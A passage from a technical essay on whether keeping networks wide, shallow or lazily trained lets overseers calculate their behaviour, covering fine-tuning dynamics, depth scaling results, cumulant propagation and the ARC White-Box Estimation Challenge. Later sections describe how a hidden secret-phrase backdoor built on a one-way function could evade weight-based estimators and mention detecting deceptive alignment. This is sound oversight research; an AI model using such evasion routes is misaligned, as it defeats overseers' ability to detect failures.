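Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the tangent kernel differently. They follow fine-tuning one update at a time and ask how training on one example changes the model's answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the method to study why models refuse harmless requests, writes the change in the log-probabilities of the possible answers to a prompt x′ after training on a prompt x as

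change at x′ = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x) + an error of order η²

Here η is the learning rate. G is the slope of the loss at x, which shows how the model's output there should change. The tangent kernel K carries that change over to x′, and A converts it into log-probabilities.

This formula, like the general kernel formula for small training steps, holds even while a network is learning new features, so it is not evidence that a whole fine-tuning run is linear. Overseers could use it instead of the restriction, recording how each update affected an important answer while developers fine-tuned as they liked. But they would have to measure the kernel throughout the run and could not calculate the result in advance.

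Even one such measurement can be large. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so K is a matrix for each pair of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers only the first token of each answer and uses an approximation to avoid running out of memory. In the earlier example of the partial version, the matrix had 100 million entries for a single output. For a full vocabulary, it would have 10¹⁸ entries even if each example trained only one token, unless overseers found a way to compress it.

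### Making fine-tuning linear on purpose

Developers can keep fine-tuning close to linear by penalizing the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning with this penalty is equivalent to learning with the tangent kernel, and analyzes how close the linear version stays to the actual fine-tuned model.

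For squared error, the penalty changes the formula for the fine-tuned output to

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + μI]⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the pretrained model and μ is the strength of the penalty. A larger μ keeps the weights closer to where they started, which makes the linear formula more accurate, but it also leaves more of the model's errors uncorrected.

The model learns rare corrections least completely. Suppose that μ equals the kernel's value for an example compared with itself, and that the kernel is zero between unrelated examples. The model then learns only half of a correction that appears once in the fine-tuning data, but 99% of one that appears 99 times. This is a problem for safety training, where the unusual cases may matter most. Developers could compensate by repeating those cases, but they would need to know which ones to repeat.

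Alternatively, developers could deploy the linear model itself. The formula would then describe the deployed model exactly. But each answer would require both the pretrained model's output and its rate of change in the direction of the new weights, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the output alone.

The performance a current language model would lose either way is uncertain. The 4-point average comes from a small model sorting text into a few categories, with at most 64 examples of each. Developers now fine-tune much larger models to write long answers and use tools, often with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) studies the dynamics of that stage. Malladi and colleagues' argument for linearity assumes that the pretrained model can already nearly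 do the task, which is least likely when fine-tuning teaches a model something new.

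## What it costs to keep networks wide and shallow

The moderate version of the restriction limits only a network's shape, keeping the depth-to-width ratio L/n small. At the shapes developers already use, this seems to reduce capability very little, since standard transformers of a fixed size gain little from extra depth. Making L/n far smaller than it is today would reduce capability much more, and shallow networks may also do worse on tasks that take many steps of reasoning.

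### Shape and loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many shapes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). Such a network with L layers of width n has about 12Ln² of these parameters, so using a quarter as many layers, each twice as wide, keeps its size the same and divides L/n by eight.

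At a fixed size, a network's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 layers of 4,288 neurons reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers of 1,600, although its ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 21 times smaller (0.0014 instead of 0.03).

A small reduction in loss can require much more computation. In these experiments, loss scaled as computation to the power −0.05, so lowering it by 1% took about 22% more computation, and lowering it by 3% took about 80% more. The six-layer network's shape therefore raised the computation needed by up to 80%.

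Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Don't be lazy* that this study led many developers to make language models about 100 times as wide as they are deep. GPT-3's ratio is 128. These models already have an L/n of about 0.01, so their developers would have to change very little under the moderate version.

But Dey and colleagues doubt that the study tested deep networks fairly. Under the usual parameterization, the best learning rate and initial weights change with depth, so settings that suit shallow networks make deep ones perform worse. Wide networks might have looked nearly as good as deep ones only because the deep ones trained badly.

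### Giving deep networks a fair trial

Dey and colleagues divide what each residual block adds to the signal by a power of the depth:

next layer = previous layer + (block's own computation) / L^α

Ordinary transformers use α = 0. Dey and colleagues compare α = 0.5 and α = 1, adjusting learning rates and other settings to match, and call the α = 1 version CompleteP.

The power α decides how much the signal grows at the random start. In a simple ReLU network with a common choice of initial weights and no normalization, the average squared signal grows by a factor of

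(1 + 1/L^(2α))^L

With 100 layers, that is about 10³⁰ for α = 0, 2.7 for α = 0.5 and 1.01 for α = 1. When α is 1, the random parts of the blocks hardly accumulate, so differences between random starts shouldn't grow much with depth either. A network might then start close to the solvable limit even if its L/n is not small. This would relax the restriction on shape only at initialization, because CompleteP is designed to make every layer learn features.

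Dey and colleagues trained models with 75 million to 1.9 billion total parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter. A learning rate tuned on two layers remained close to the best one at 128 layers only with CompleteP. The table gives the final loss for two shapes of the largest models, which have 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings.

| Parameterization | 32 layers of 1,984 neurons (L/n = 0.016) | 179 layers of 832 neurons (L/n = 0.22) |
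|---|---|---|
| μP (α = 0) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| CompleteP (α = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Compared with μP, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the computation at the best shape and 34.4% at 179 layers. Under μP, the deep network's loss was 0.084 higher than the wide one's, and CompleteP reduced this gap to 0.044. About half of the apparent harm from depth therefore came from poor scaling, and making up for the rest would take roughly 40% more computation.

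CompleteP also made the choice of shape less critical. A network only 11.8 times as wide as it was deep stayed within 1% of the best loss, whereas under μP it had to be at least 38.7 times as wide. This gives developers more freedom to use deep networks, for example when their hardware has little memory, but it doesn't make wide networks worse. The best shape under both parameterizations was 62 times as wide as deep.

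The best ratio of width to depth also rose with size, from 32 at 50 million parameters to 43 at 300 million and 62 at 1.5 billion. Three sizes are too few to rely on, but if the trend continues, developers of larger models will choose a smaller L/n for performance alone.

### What "lazy" means in this study

In *Don't be lazy*, Dey and colleagues define laziness layer by layer, so their 12% to 34% range doesn't measure how much more computation lazy training needs.

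Suppose a block multiplies the signal by two weights in sequence. To move the whole network's features by a fixed amount, training has to change each weight by about L^(α−1). The part of the block's response that is linear in these changes is then about 1/L, and the nonlinear part, which comes from the product of the two changes, is about L^(α−2). With 100 layers and α = 0.5, the nonlinear part is about a tenth of the linear part, ignoring constants. With α = 1, the two are comparable at any depth.

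When α is 0.5, each block in a very deep network behaves as if it were linear in its own weights. The whole network's features still change substantially, because the small changes add up over many layers. None of these networks was in the lazy regime of small γ, where features barely change anywhere.

The savings of 11.8% and 34.4% are also relative to μP, which has trouble in deep networks because its best settings shift with depth. The networks with α = 0.5, which do become lazy layer by layer, needed about 20% more computation than μP at the best shape and 24% more at 179 layers. All of these figures compare ways of scaling depth in networks that learn features, so they can't be used to estimate how much would be lost under the strict version of the restriction.

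### Whether extra layers do harm

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) argues that adding layers beyond a critical depth makes a transformer worse. Its main evidence comes from networks of width 512.

| Layers | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.543 | 3.473 | 3.435 | 3.468 | 3.441 |

The 24-layer network had 25% more parameters than the 16-layer one but had a higher loss. Fahim and Karim think this is because the training signal fades on its way back to the earliest layers. They estimate the critical depth as about 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which gives 15 layers here.

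This rise is weak evidence that depth itself does harm. Fahim and Karim used one learning rate and one random seed for every network, and did not scale the residual blocks with depth. The loss fell again at 32 layers, to within 0.006 of its lowest value, although their penalty for excess depth should have nearly doubled. The rise of 0.033 is also less than a third of their formula's typical error, 0.113. Their rule fails on one of their larger experiments, where the best model with about 3 billion parameters had 40 layers and the rule would have allowed only 19. They acknowledge that better methods for stabilizing deep networks might raise the limit.

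They also conclude that width should grow much faster than depth as computation increases. But below the critical depth, their formula for the loss depends only on the total number of parameters and the amount of data, so it can't be used to choose between shapes.

Their larger experiments are more useful because they keep the number of parameters roughly fixed. At about 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.847 with 12 layers, 2.821 with 24 and 2.978 with 80. At about 7 billion, it was 2.298 with 32 layers and 2.417 with 64. The single learning rate is still a problem, and the CompleteP results suggest that better scaling would have narrowed these gaps.

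*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, using ten transformer architectures and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The models ranged from 76 times as wide as deep down to 9 times. The architectures differ mainly in how layers pass signals to one another. For example, Hyper-Connections carry four parallel streams of signals and learn how to mix them, while Full Attention Residuals let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers.

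| Architecture | Loss with 16 layers of 1,216 neurons | Loss with 32 layers of 896 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The standard transformer got slightly worse with depth even with a tuned learning rate, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers. Whether depth helps or hurts therefore depends on how the layers are connected.

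In a standard transformer, many of the later layers make small and similar changes. When Wang and colleagues swapped pairs of later layers, the loss changed by more than 15% for about 8% of the pairs in the standard transformer, 35% with Hyper-Connections and 46% with Full Attention Residuals.

Among standard transformers of this size, the widest shape did best, so keeping L/n small did not worsen the loss. With Hyper-Connections, choosing 16 layers over 32 raised the loss by 1.1%. By the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, making up that difference would take about 25% more computation. Even so, the wide network with Hyper-Connections did better than the best standard transformer.

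Recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, not all of which work best in deep networks. Block Attention Residuals, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, did best with 20 layers of 1,120 neurons. Its loss was then 2.715, about the same as the full version's with 32 layers. A more stable variant of Hyper-Connections did best with 24 layers.

Wide networks also need less computation and memory to run. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the computation rose from about 3.0 trillion operations in the widest shape to 4.4 trillion in the deepest, and the memory for storing the prompt more than doubled. For a developer who serves a model to many users, these savings could offset some of the disadvantage of a wide shape.

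### Going far below current shapes

An overseer might need a much smaller depth-to-width ratio (L/n) than developers use now. Roberts and Yaida estimate that questions about a thousand neurons could require a ratio as low as 0.0003 in a network without residual connections.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, provide a formula that can price this. They write the loss of a language model as

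loss = A/n + B/L + (a term for limited data) + (a constant)

The loss formula, fitted to the Chinchilla models (a family of language models from 2022), gives a best width of about 64 times the depth. Width-to-depth ratios between 20 and 180 raise the part of the loss above the constant term by less than 5%. At the best ratio, the width term is twice as large as the depth term.

Now suppose a developer multiplies the ratio of width to depth by x while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The width grows by x^(1/3) and the depth shrinks by x^(2/3), so the width and depth terms together change by a factor of

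S = (2/3) x^(−1/3) + (1/3) x^(2/3)

In this formula, the loss falls as the cube root of both model size and data, so making up for S takes about S³ times as much computation. The table applies this to a network with GPT-3's 174 billion parameters.

| Width divided by depth | L/n | Shape of the network | Computation compared with the best shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.016 | 152 layers of about 9,750 neurons | 1 |
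| 128 | 0.008 | 96 layers of 12,288 neurons | 1.2 times |
| 640 | 0.0016 | 33 layers of about 21,000 neurons | 6 times |
| 3,300 | 0.0003 | 11 layers of about 36,000 neurons | 110 times |

The last two rows are far outside the range where Liu and Gore found the loss to be flat, so they are rough extrapolations and may be too high. The formula implies that the six-layer network of Kaplan and colleagues would need nearly seven times as much computation as their 48-layer network, but the measured gap in loss corresponds to less than twice as much. Similarly, when Fahim and Karim used 16 layers instead of 40 in a model with 3 billion parameters, the loss rose by an amount that about 30% more computation would offset, while the formula implies nearly 90%. Neither team scaled for depth when training its deep networks, though, which made the wide ones look better than they should.

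On either estimate, staying near GPT-3's shape sacrifices little capability. Shrinking the depth-to-width ratio L/n by another factor of 25 would probably sacrifice a lot, and overseers would have to hope that residual connections make such a small ratio unnecessary.

### Depth and reasoning

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them take little reasoning to predict. Depth could therefore matter more for hard problems than the loss suggests.

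*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer model, using the same number of parameters (about 1 billion) and the same computation for both. The deeper model consistently scored higher on an average of six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. If both models have about 12Ln² parameters, the ratio of depth to width, L/n, was roughly 0.024 for the deep one and 0.003 for the wide one. The result is therefore evidence against using ratios far below current ones, but not against current ratios.

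Evidence about mathematics points to deeper networks. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that models of mathematics and images did best when they were only about five times as wide as deep, an L/n of 0.2. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a study of grade-school-style math problems, models with 20 layers of only 576 neurons performed very well. The researchers also tested how well each layer identified the quantities the answer depended on. Early layers were good at identifying quantities close to the question, while later layers could also identify ones several steps away. This suggests that depth would help because a model needs enough layers to work through a chain of inferences without writing it down.

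*DepthBench* provides more recent evidence, but its results depend on the architecture. Deeper networks with Hyper-Connections or Full Attention Residuals were better at predicting the text of science and math solutions, while standard transformers showed a weaker or irregular trend. The experiment doesn't establish that depth matters more for reasoning than for loss, because predicting a given solution is easier than finding one, and the ordinary loss of the first two architectures also improved with depth.

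*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study by Petty and colleagues in which adding depth brought diminishing returns on compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The theory of in-context regression by Bordelon and colleagues helps explain why some tasks need more depth than others. In their simplified attention model, each layer performs roughly one step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. If the inputs have the same statistics in every prompt, the model can memorize those statistics, and one layer is enough once prompts are long. If the statistics change from prompt to prompt, more layers help at any prompt length. The memorized solution also fails when the statistics change after training. A wide, shallow network that does well on a narrow set of tasks may therefore be too shallow for a general model.

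A shallow model might compensate by writing out more of its reasoning. If each layer could perform one step, a 96-layer network could complete 90 dependent steps in a single pass, while an 11-layer network would need nine passes. Neither *DepthBench* nor the CompleteP experiments tested models that reason at length in text, so they don't show how well this would work.

### Loops and mixtures of experts

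Some models, reportedly including OpenAI's Astra, run signals through the same layers several times, which makes it less clear what L should count. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines a 543-million-parameter language model with 16 ordinary layers and two further blocks that it applies four times each. After pretraining, the loss was 2.90 when the model stopped after one round and 2.63 after two. But when the researchers kept the total at eight block applications and varied only how many rounds were distinct, the loss barely changed between one, two and four. Most of the apparent benefit of more rounds therefore did not come from genuine extra depth. This result comes from one model, and Bordelon and colleagues cite other experiments in which extra depth or looping helped with Sudoku and math problems.

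Loops are also a problem for the theory because the calculation for deep linear networks assumes that each layer's weights are drawn independently at random, while a loop reuses the same weights. A small L/n therefore guarantees less in a looped network, even if each repetition is counted as a layer.

The penalties above come from dense networks, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Dey and colleagues did not study these models, but note that such models can add capacity without adding depth. Developers might therefore be able to keep L small with little penalty. It is less clear what n would be, because only a small fraction of a layer's neurons may process each token.

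## What oversight a tractable network allows

Keeping a network wide and shallow sacrifices little capability at the shapes developers already use, but it is only worth doing if it helps overseers. They need to know what a particular trained network will do on the inputs it receives in use, and how often it will fail badly. The best method so far for calculating this from the weights can need far less computation than sampling. It works best when the depth-to-width ratio L/n is small, but its guarantees cover only untrained networks.

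### One network instead of an average

Most of the theory in the earlier sections fixes an input and averages over random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead fix the weights of one network and average over random inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network without attention.) Physicists call an average over weights annealed and an average for fixed weights quenched.

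A ReLU network with one hidden layer shows how much the two can differ. Suppose it has n inputs, n hidden neurons and n outputs, and every weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 2/n. Averaged over random networks, each output is zero, because an outgoing weight is as likely to be negative as positive. For one given network, the average of output i over Gaussian inputs is

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / √(2π)

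where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of hidden neuron j's list of incoming weights and Wᵢⱼ is the outgoing weight. In a wide network, this average typically lies about 0.8 above or below zero, while the output varies around it by about 1.2 from one input to the next. An overseer who used the theory of random networks would predict zero for every output and miss a large part of what this network does.

Networks with more hidden layers have no exact formula this simple, because the signals entering the second layer are only approximately Gaussian. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate how far those signals depart from a Gaussian distribution.

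### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

Cumulant propagation carries a statistical summary of the signals through the network without running any inputs. The summary consists of cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are the covariances between pairs. Third-order cumulants describe triples of neurons and are zero for a Gaussian.

With K = 2, the method is called covariance propagation:

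1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariances.
2. Multiply by the weights. If the signals have means μ and covariances Σ, the weighted sums entering the next layer have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
3. Apply the ReLU. Treat each sum as Gaussian and use exact formulas for its new mean and variance. For two different neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is on and by the probability that the second is on.
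4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the means.

Suppose two neurons each receive a sum with mean 1 and variance 1, and the sums have covariance 0.1. Each neuron is on 84% of the time. After the ReLU, each has mean 1.08 and variance 0.75, and their covariance is 0.1 × 0.84², or about 0.071. The first neglected term would add only 0.0003.

That term is small because the covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is only about 1/√n. A neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances separately. When K is odd, they also track one extra number, which for K = 1 is the total variance. Without these two refinements, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

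Third-order propagation needs a table with a number for every triple of neurons, which is 17 million entries at width 256. Wu and colleagues store the table as products of smaller ones, which reduces computation by a factor of about n, the network's width.

### Accuracy for the same computation

Estimating a network's average output by running N random inputs gives a squared error of 1/N, in units of the output's variance. Covariance propagation takes about as much computation as running 2n inputs through a network of width n. Sampling that many inputs gives a squared error of 1/(2n), while the squared error of covariance propagation falls as 1/n², so covariance propagation is more accurate in a wide enough network. In general, the squared error of order-K propagation falls as 1/n^K.

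Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of any fixed depth, their best method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor of n, to reach the same accuracy when the target squared error is about 1/n² or smaller. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) agree with it.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions sometimes matched sampling with less than 1/100 of the computation. With two hidden layers the advantage was about 1,000-fold, but with eight the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new methods often take longer to run than sampling, because Wu and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

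The results for rare events matter more to an overseer. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold, so that each output showed whether a neuron's signal exceeded 3. Third-order propagation used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 sampled inputs. With that many samples, an event rarer than about 1 in 5,695 will probably never appear, and guessing a probability of zero is more accurate than sampling. For events 100 times rarer than that (about two in a million), propagation still had a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about six million inputs to do as well, which is about 1,100 times as much computation. Propagation remained more accurate than every other method they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

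These errors are small enough for an overseer to rule out a failure. However, the 30% is an average over many random networks, so it does not bound the error for any single one. The event is also easy to calculate because a neuron's signal in a random network becomes very large when many small contributions happen to add up, which a nearly Gaussian description captures well. A failure triggered by one secret phrase does not arise this way.

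In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center hopes that good mechanistic estimates for frontier models could expose deceptive alignment during training, even if the model's behavior looks harmless on every training input. Developers could also train the model on the estimate. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare and very harmful event, so the model may never learn to avoid it. A calculated loss could include the event's probability from the start.

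### How depth erodes the advantage

The error of sampling does not grow with depth, but the error of cumulant propagation does. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most

c × (L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. Their experiments at width 256 roughly follow this rule when L is large. So the ratio that controls the spread of random networks also seems to control how accurately we can calculate the behavior of one of them. This is the most direct support so far for the moderate version of the restriction.

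But a small L/n does not guarantee an advantage over sampling. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper asked whether width, depth or their ratio decides which method does better, and another researcher, jamesrahenry, replied with measurements on random ReLU networks. The table gives the median squared error of covariance propagation divided by that of sampling with the same computation, so values below 1 favor propagation.

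| Hidden layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

A network with four layers of 128 neurons has the same L/n as one with 32 layers of 1,024, but propagation's advantage over sampling is 20-fold in the first and only 3-fold in the second. The conjecture explains this drop. If the error of covariance propagation grows as (L/n)² and the error of sampling with the same amount of compute is 1/(2n), the ratio of propagation's error to sampling's grows as L²/n. Doubling both width and depth leaves propagation's error unchanged, but sampling improves because the compute that propagation uses is now enough to sample twice as many inputs.

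For a network with GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, L²/n is 0.75. If the pattern in the table holds, covariance propagation would have about a third of sampling's error at that ratio. This estimate extrapolates to an untrained, plain ReLU network of that size, whereas GPT-3 is a trained transformer.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. According to AIcrowd, entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer over Gaussian inputs. They may use any method, including sampling, within a limited number of arithmetic operations. The example task had 8 layers of 256 neurons, but Phase 1 used 32 layers of the same width, with a compute budget equal to about 65,000 runs of the network.

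| Networks | L/n | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 256 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.016 | Propagation sometimes needed less than 1/100 of sampling's computation |
| 32 layers of 256 (Phase 1) | 0.125 | The best methods tended to be variations of sampling |
| 16 layers of 1,024 (Phase 2) | 0.016 | One third-order method scored about 200 times better than sampling |

The Phase 1 result comes from the organizers' own summary in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The Phase 2 score comes from the public leaderboard, but the prize ranking depends on a later run with unseen networks.

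*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from third-order propagation fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. This is probably the gain over covariance propagation, since sampling beat both methods at 32 layers. The third-order error grew by a larger factor each time the depth doubled, first 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8. The conjectured rule predicts a factor of 8 each time, so by 32 layers the error was growing faster than predicted. The survey attributes this to errors in the estimated means, which pass through each layer at nearly full strength, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. Adding higher orders did not help, and beyond some order it can make the estimate worse, as in an asymptotic series.

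Two teams built both a sampler and an analytic estimator. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team's paper, reports that the team's sampler scored 23 times better than its analytic method. Team Puffi's sampler scored 18 times better than its analytic method, according to the census.

The sampling methods were much more sophisticated than random testing. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. At least four teams replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 evenly arranged ones. This method relies on Gaussian inputs and the absence of biases, so it would not carry over to a language model. Team Puffi also calculated the signals analytically through the ninth layer and used the result to correct its samples, which cut the final error by 17.6%. That approach might carry over, letting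 an overseer use a rough calculation to make ordinary tests more accurate.

The scoring also put methods that use little computation at a disadvantage. Entrants got no credit for using less than a tenth of the budget, and covariance propagation used only 0.8%, so samplers could use 13 times as much computation without a penalty. With equal computation, covariance propagation and sampling were about even at this shape (1.04 in the earlier table).

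The most successful entrants published nothing. A rescoring removed two entries with implausibly small errors, and when the census was updated in August, the entrant then in the lead had not explained their method. Phase 1 therefore shows that the published propagation methods fail at this depth, but not that every possible calculation would fail.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to give propagation a better chance. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, documents an entry that ranked around tenth in September. Moving from covariance propagation to third order cut the squared error 88-fold but took about 21 times as much computation. An approximate fourth-order term then halved the error. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, so a score 200 times better than sampling's means roughly the same accuracy for 1/200 of the computation.

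The published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget at this shape. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget, partly by storing departures from a Gaussian more compactly. Every ReLU layer contributes some departure, which all the later layers transform. Keeping only the four newest contributions made the error more than 20 times larger. But after a few layers, each old contribution was concentrated in fewer directions, so 504aldo could store it in a smaller table. Some of the method's constants came from fitting eight of the contest's public networks and might need refitting for a different shape.

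The leaders at that time had not published their methods. Their scores were about half of 504aldo's, where lower is better. The Alignment Research Center expected even 16 layers to be a challenge, but it believes a method whose error does not grow with depth is possible.

### What training changes

All these methods neglect most higher-order cumulants, which are small when the weights are random. Training can make particular ones large.

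Suppose three neurons each carry a signal of +1 or −1. The first two are independent, and the third is their product. Each signal averages zero and no two are correlated, so their means and covariances are the same as for three independent signals. A neuron in the next layer fires only when all three signals are −1. It never fires, because the product of two −1s is +1, whereas with independent signals it would fire one time in eight. Only the third-order cumulant shows the difference, and a similar dependence among ten signals can go undetected by every method below tenth order.

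Random weights rarely produce such an arrangement in a wide network, but training will produce one if it lowers the loss. A layer of 12,288 neurons has about 300 billion third-order cumulants for distinct neurons, and about 2 × 10³⁴ of tenth order. An estimator can't track them all, so it needs a way to identify the ones that matter.

Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16. They used gradient descent on a loss estimated by calculation instead of from sampled examples. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random. They also cite Fischer and colleagues, who used covariance propagation to train small networks on handwritten digits. So the method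 does not fail as soon as training starts, but neither experiment tested whether it finds rare failures in a trained network.

### Why overseers may have to watch training

The Alignment Research Center's wider program rests on the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can do at least as well as any other estimation procedure, including sampling. This is known as the matching sampling principle. The intuition is that choosing which inputs to check should never be worse than checking them blindly. If the principle is true, we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play.

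An important condition of the conjecture is that the estimator also receives a record of how the weights were chosen. Suppose someone generates a million random networks and keeps the one for which cumulant propagation is most wrong. Sampling works as well on that network as on any other, but the guarantee for cumulant propagation is an average over all random networks, so it provides almost no assurance about one chosen for being an exception. Gradient descent selects weights far more strongly than this, although it selects for low loss rather than for estimator error.

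Some structure can also be practically impossible to find after training. One-way functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network applies one to each prompt and misbehaves only when the result equals a value stored in its weights. An overseer could read the stored value but could not work out which phrase produces it. If the phrase appeared in the training data, someone who followed the training run could have noted it when it first affected the weights. Ordinary training may never hide anything this thoroughly, but the example suggests that no practical method can explain every finished network from its weights alone. Wu and colleagues expect that explaining weights, whether learned or deliberately chosen, will require access to the process that produced them.

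The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes giving the estimator "advice", a record of which higher-order cumulants to track. The advice would start empty, because propagation already handles random weights, and a second algorithm would update it after every gradient step. The group compares this to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case and the update as the inductive step. One training step changes the network only slightly, so finding what is new should be easier than explaining the whole network after training.

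The advice might be a new probability distribution for the weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical random draw from it. In the three-signal example, the distribution would specify that the third signal is the product of the other two and leave everything else random. The group does not think this idea works exactly as stated, again because of one-way functions. If a network began by computing a one-way function of its own weights, the estimator might need a compact description of the result, which a description of the weights would not provide.

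Nobody has published an algorithm for the update step, so we can't say how much computation it would add to training. The step would also have to run during training, and overseers would therefore need the developer's cooperation from the beginning. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not use it.

### Inputs without a formula

The proofs and the contest both assume Gaussian inputs. More generally, the estimator needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of the loss. Wu and colleagues say such descriptions exist for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Chatbot prompts have no such description, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to inputs available only as examples.

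Overseers could measure the means and covariances of real prompts and start the propagation from those. Fischer and colleagues did this with images, separately for each class. This may be good enough for common behavior, but for rare failures it has the same weakness as testing, because statistics from a sample of prompts carry no information about a phrase that is missing from the sample.

The stored-value example shows that an estimate of how often a network fails on random prompts can be correct and still miss the danger. If the value has 40 bits, a random prompt matches it about once in a trillion tries, and an overseer can calculate that without knowing the phrase. But a user who knows the phrase can trigger the failure every time.

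### Whether restricted training would close the gap

Wu and colleagues did not test lazily trained networks, so the rest of this section is inference from formulas in earlier sections.

Lazy training keeps every weight close to its random starting value, but that alone does not make the network behave like a random one. For example, a layer might have n = 10,000 neurons with signals of about +1 or −1 and an output prefactor of 1/√n. If each outgoing weight moves by 0.01, the output changes by about 0.01 when the moves have random signs, but by 1 when each move has the same sign as its neuron's signal. Training coordinates the moves with the signals, so an estimator that relies on random signs could fail even though no single weight has moved far.

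Lazy training gives a formula for the structure it adds. With squared error and training to completion, the trained network's output at x is the output of the random starting network, f₀(x), plus a weighted sum of kernels Θ(x, xₖ), with one coefficient for each training input xₖ. We can average both parts over Gaussian inputs x. Cumulant propagation gives the average of f₀. In a very wide network, the kernel Θ depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so its average is an ordinary integral that depends only on the length of xₖ. An overseer could therefore calculate the average output of a lazily trained network, using the training examples and their coefficients as the advice.

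Rare failures would still be difficult to detect. If one training example in a million teaches the network a harmful answer, the network gives that answer for the example and for inputs close to it. Random Gaussian inputs with a thousand dimensions almost never land that close, so the example hardly affects the average. But the formula lists every example that contributes to an answer, so an overseer could search a million examples instead of every possible input. This search would miss a harmful answer that arises from a blend of harmless examples.

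Keeping L/n small while allowing strong feature learning would help less. It makes the random part of a network easier to calculate, but under μP the learned part does not shrink as the network gets wider. Covariance propagation does just as badly on the three-signal arrangement in a layer of 10,000 neurons as in a layer of 100. A wide, shallow network would be useful only alongside some method for describing what it has learned.

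Mean-field theory might provide part of that method. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, the trained neurons are independent draws from a new distribution, given the errors that all the neurons share. This distribution is close to what the Alignment Research Center wants the advice to describe. But a few neurons that respond to a secret phrase would be rare draws from it, so an estimator would have to examine the actual weights to detect them.

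Restricting only fine-tuning would leave most of the problem unsolved, because f₀ would then be the pretrained model, and calculating a trained network's average output is still an open problem.

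## Physics methods for strong coupling and whether they transfer

Physicists often make accurate predictions about systems in which no quantity is small, such as the quarks inside a proton. The case for restricting training assumes that theorists know the size of their errors only where some quantity is small. If the physicists' methods worked on neural networks, developers would have less reason to keep L/n or γ small.

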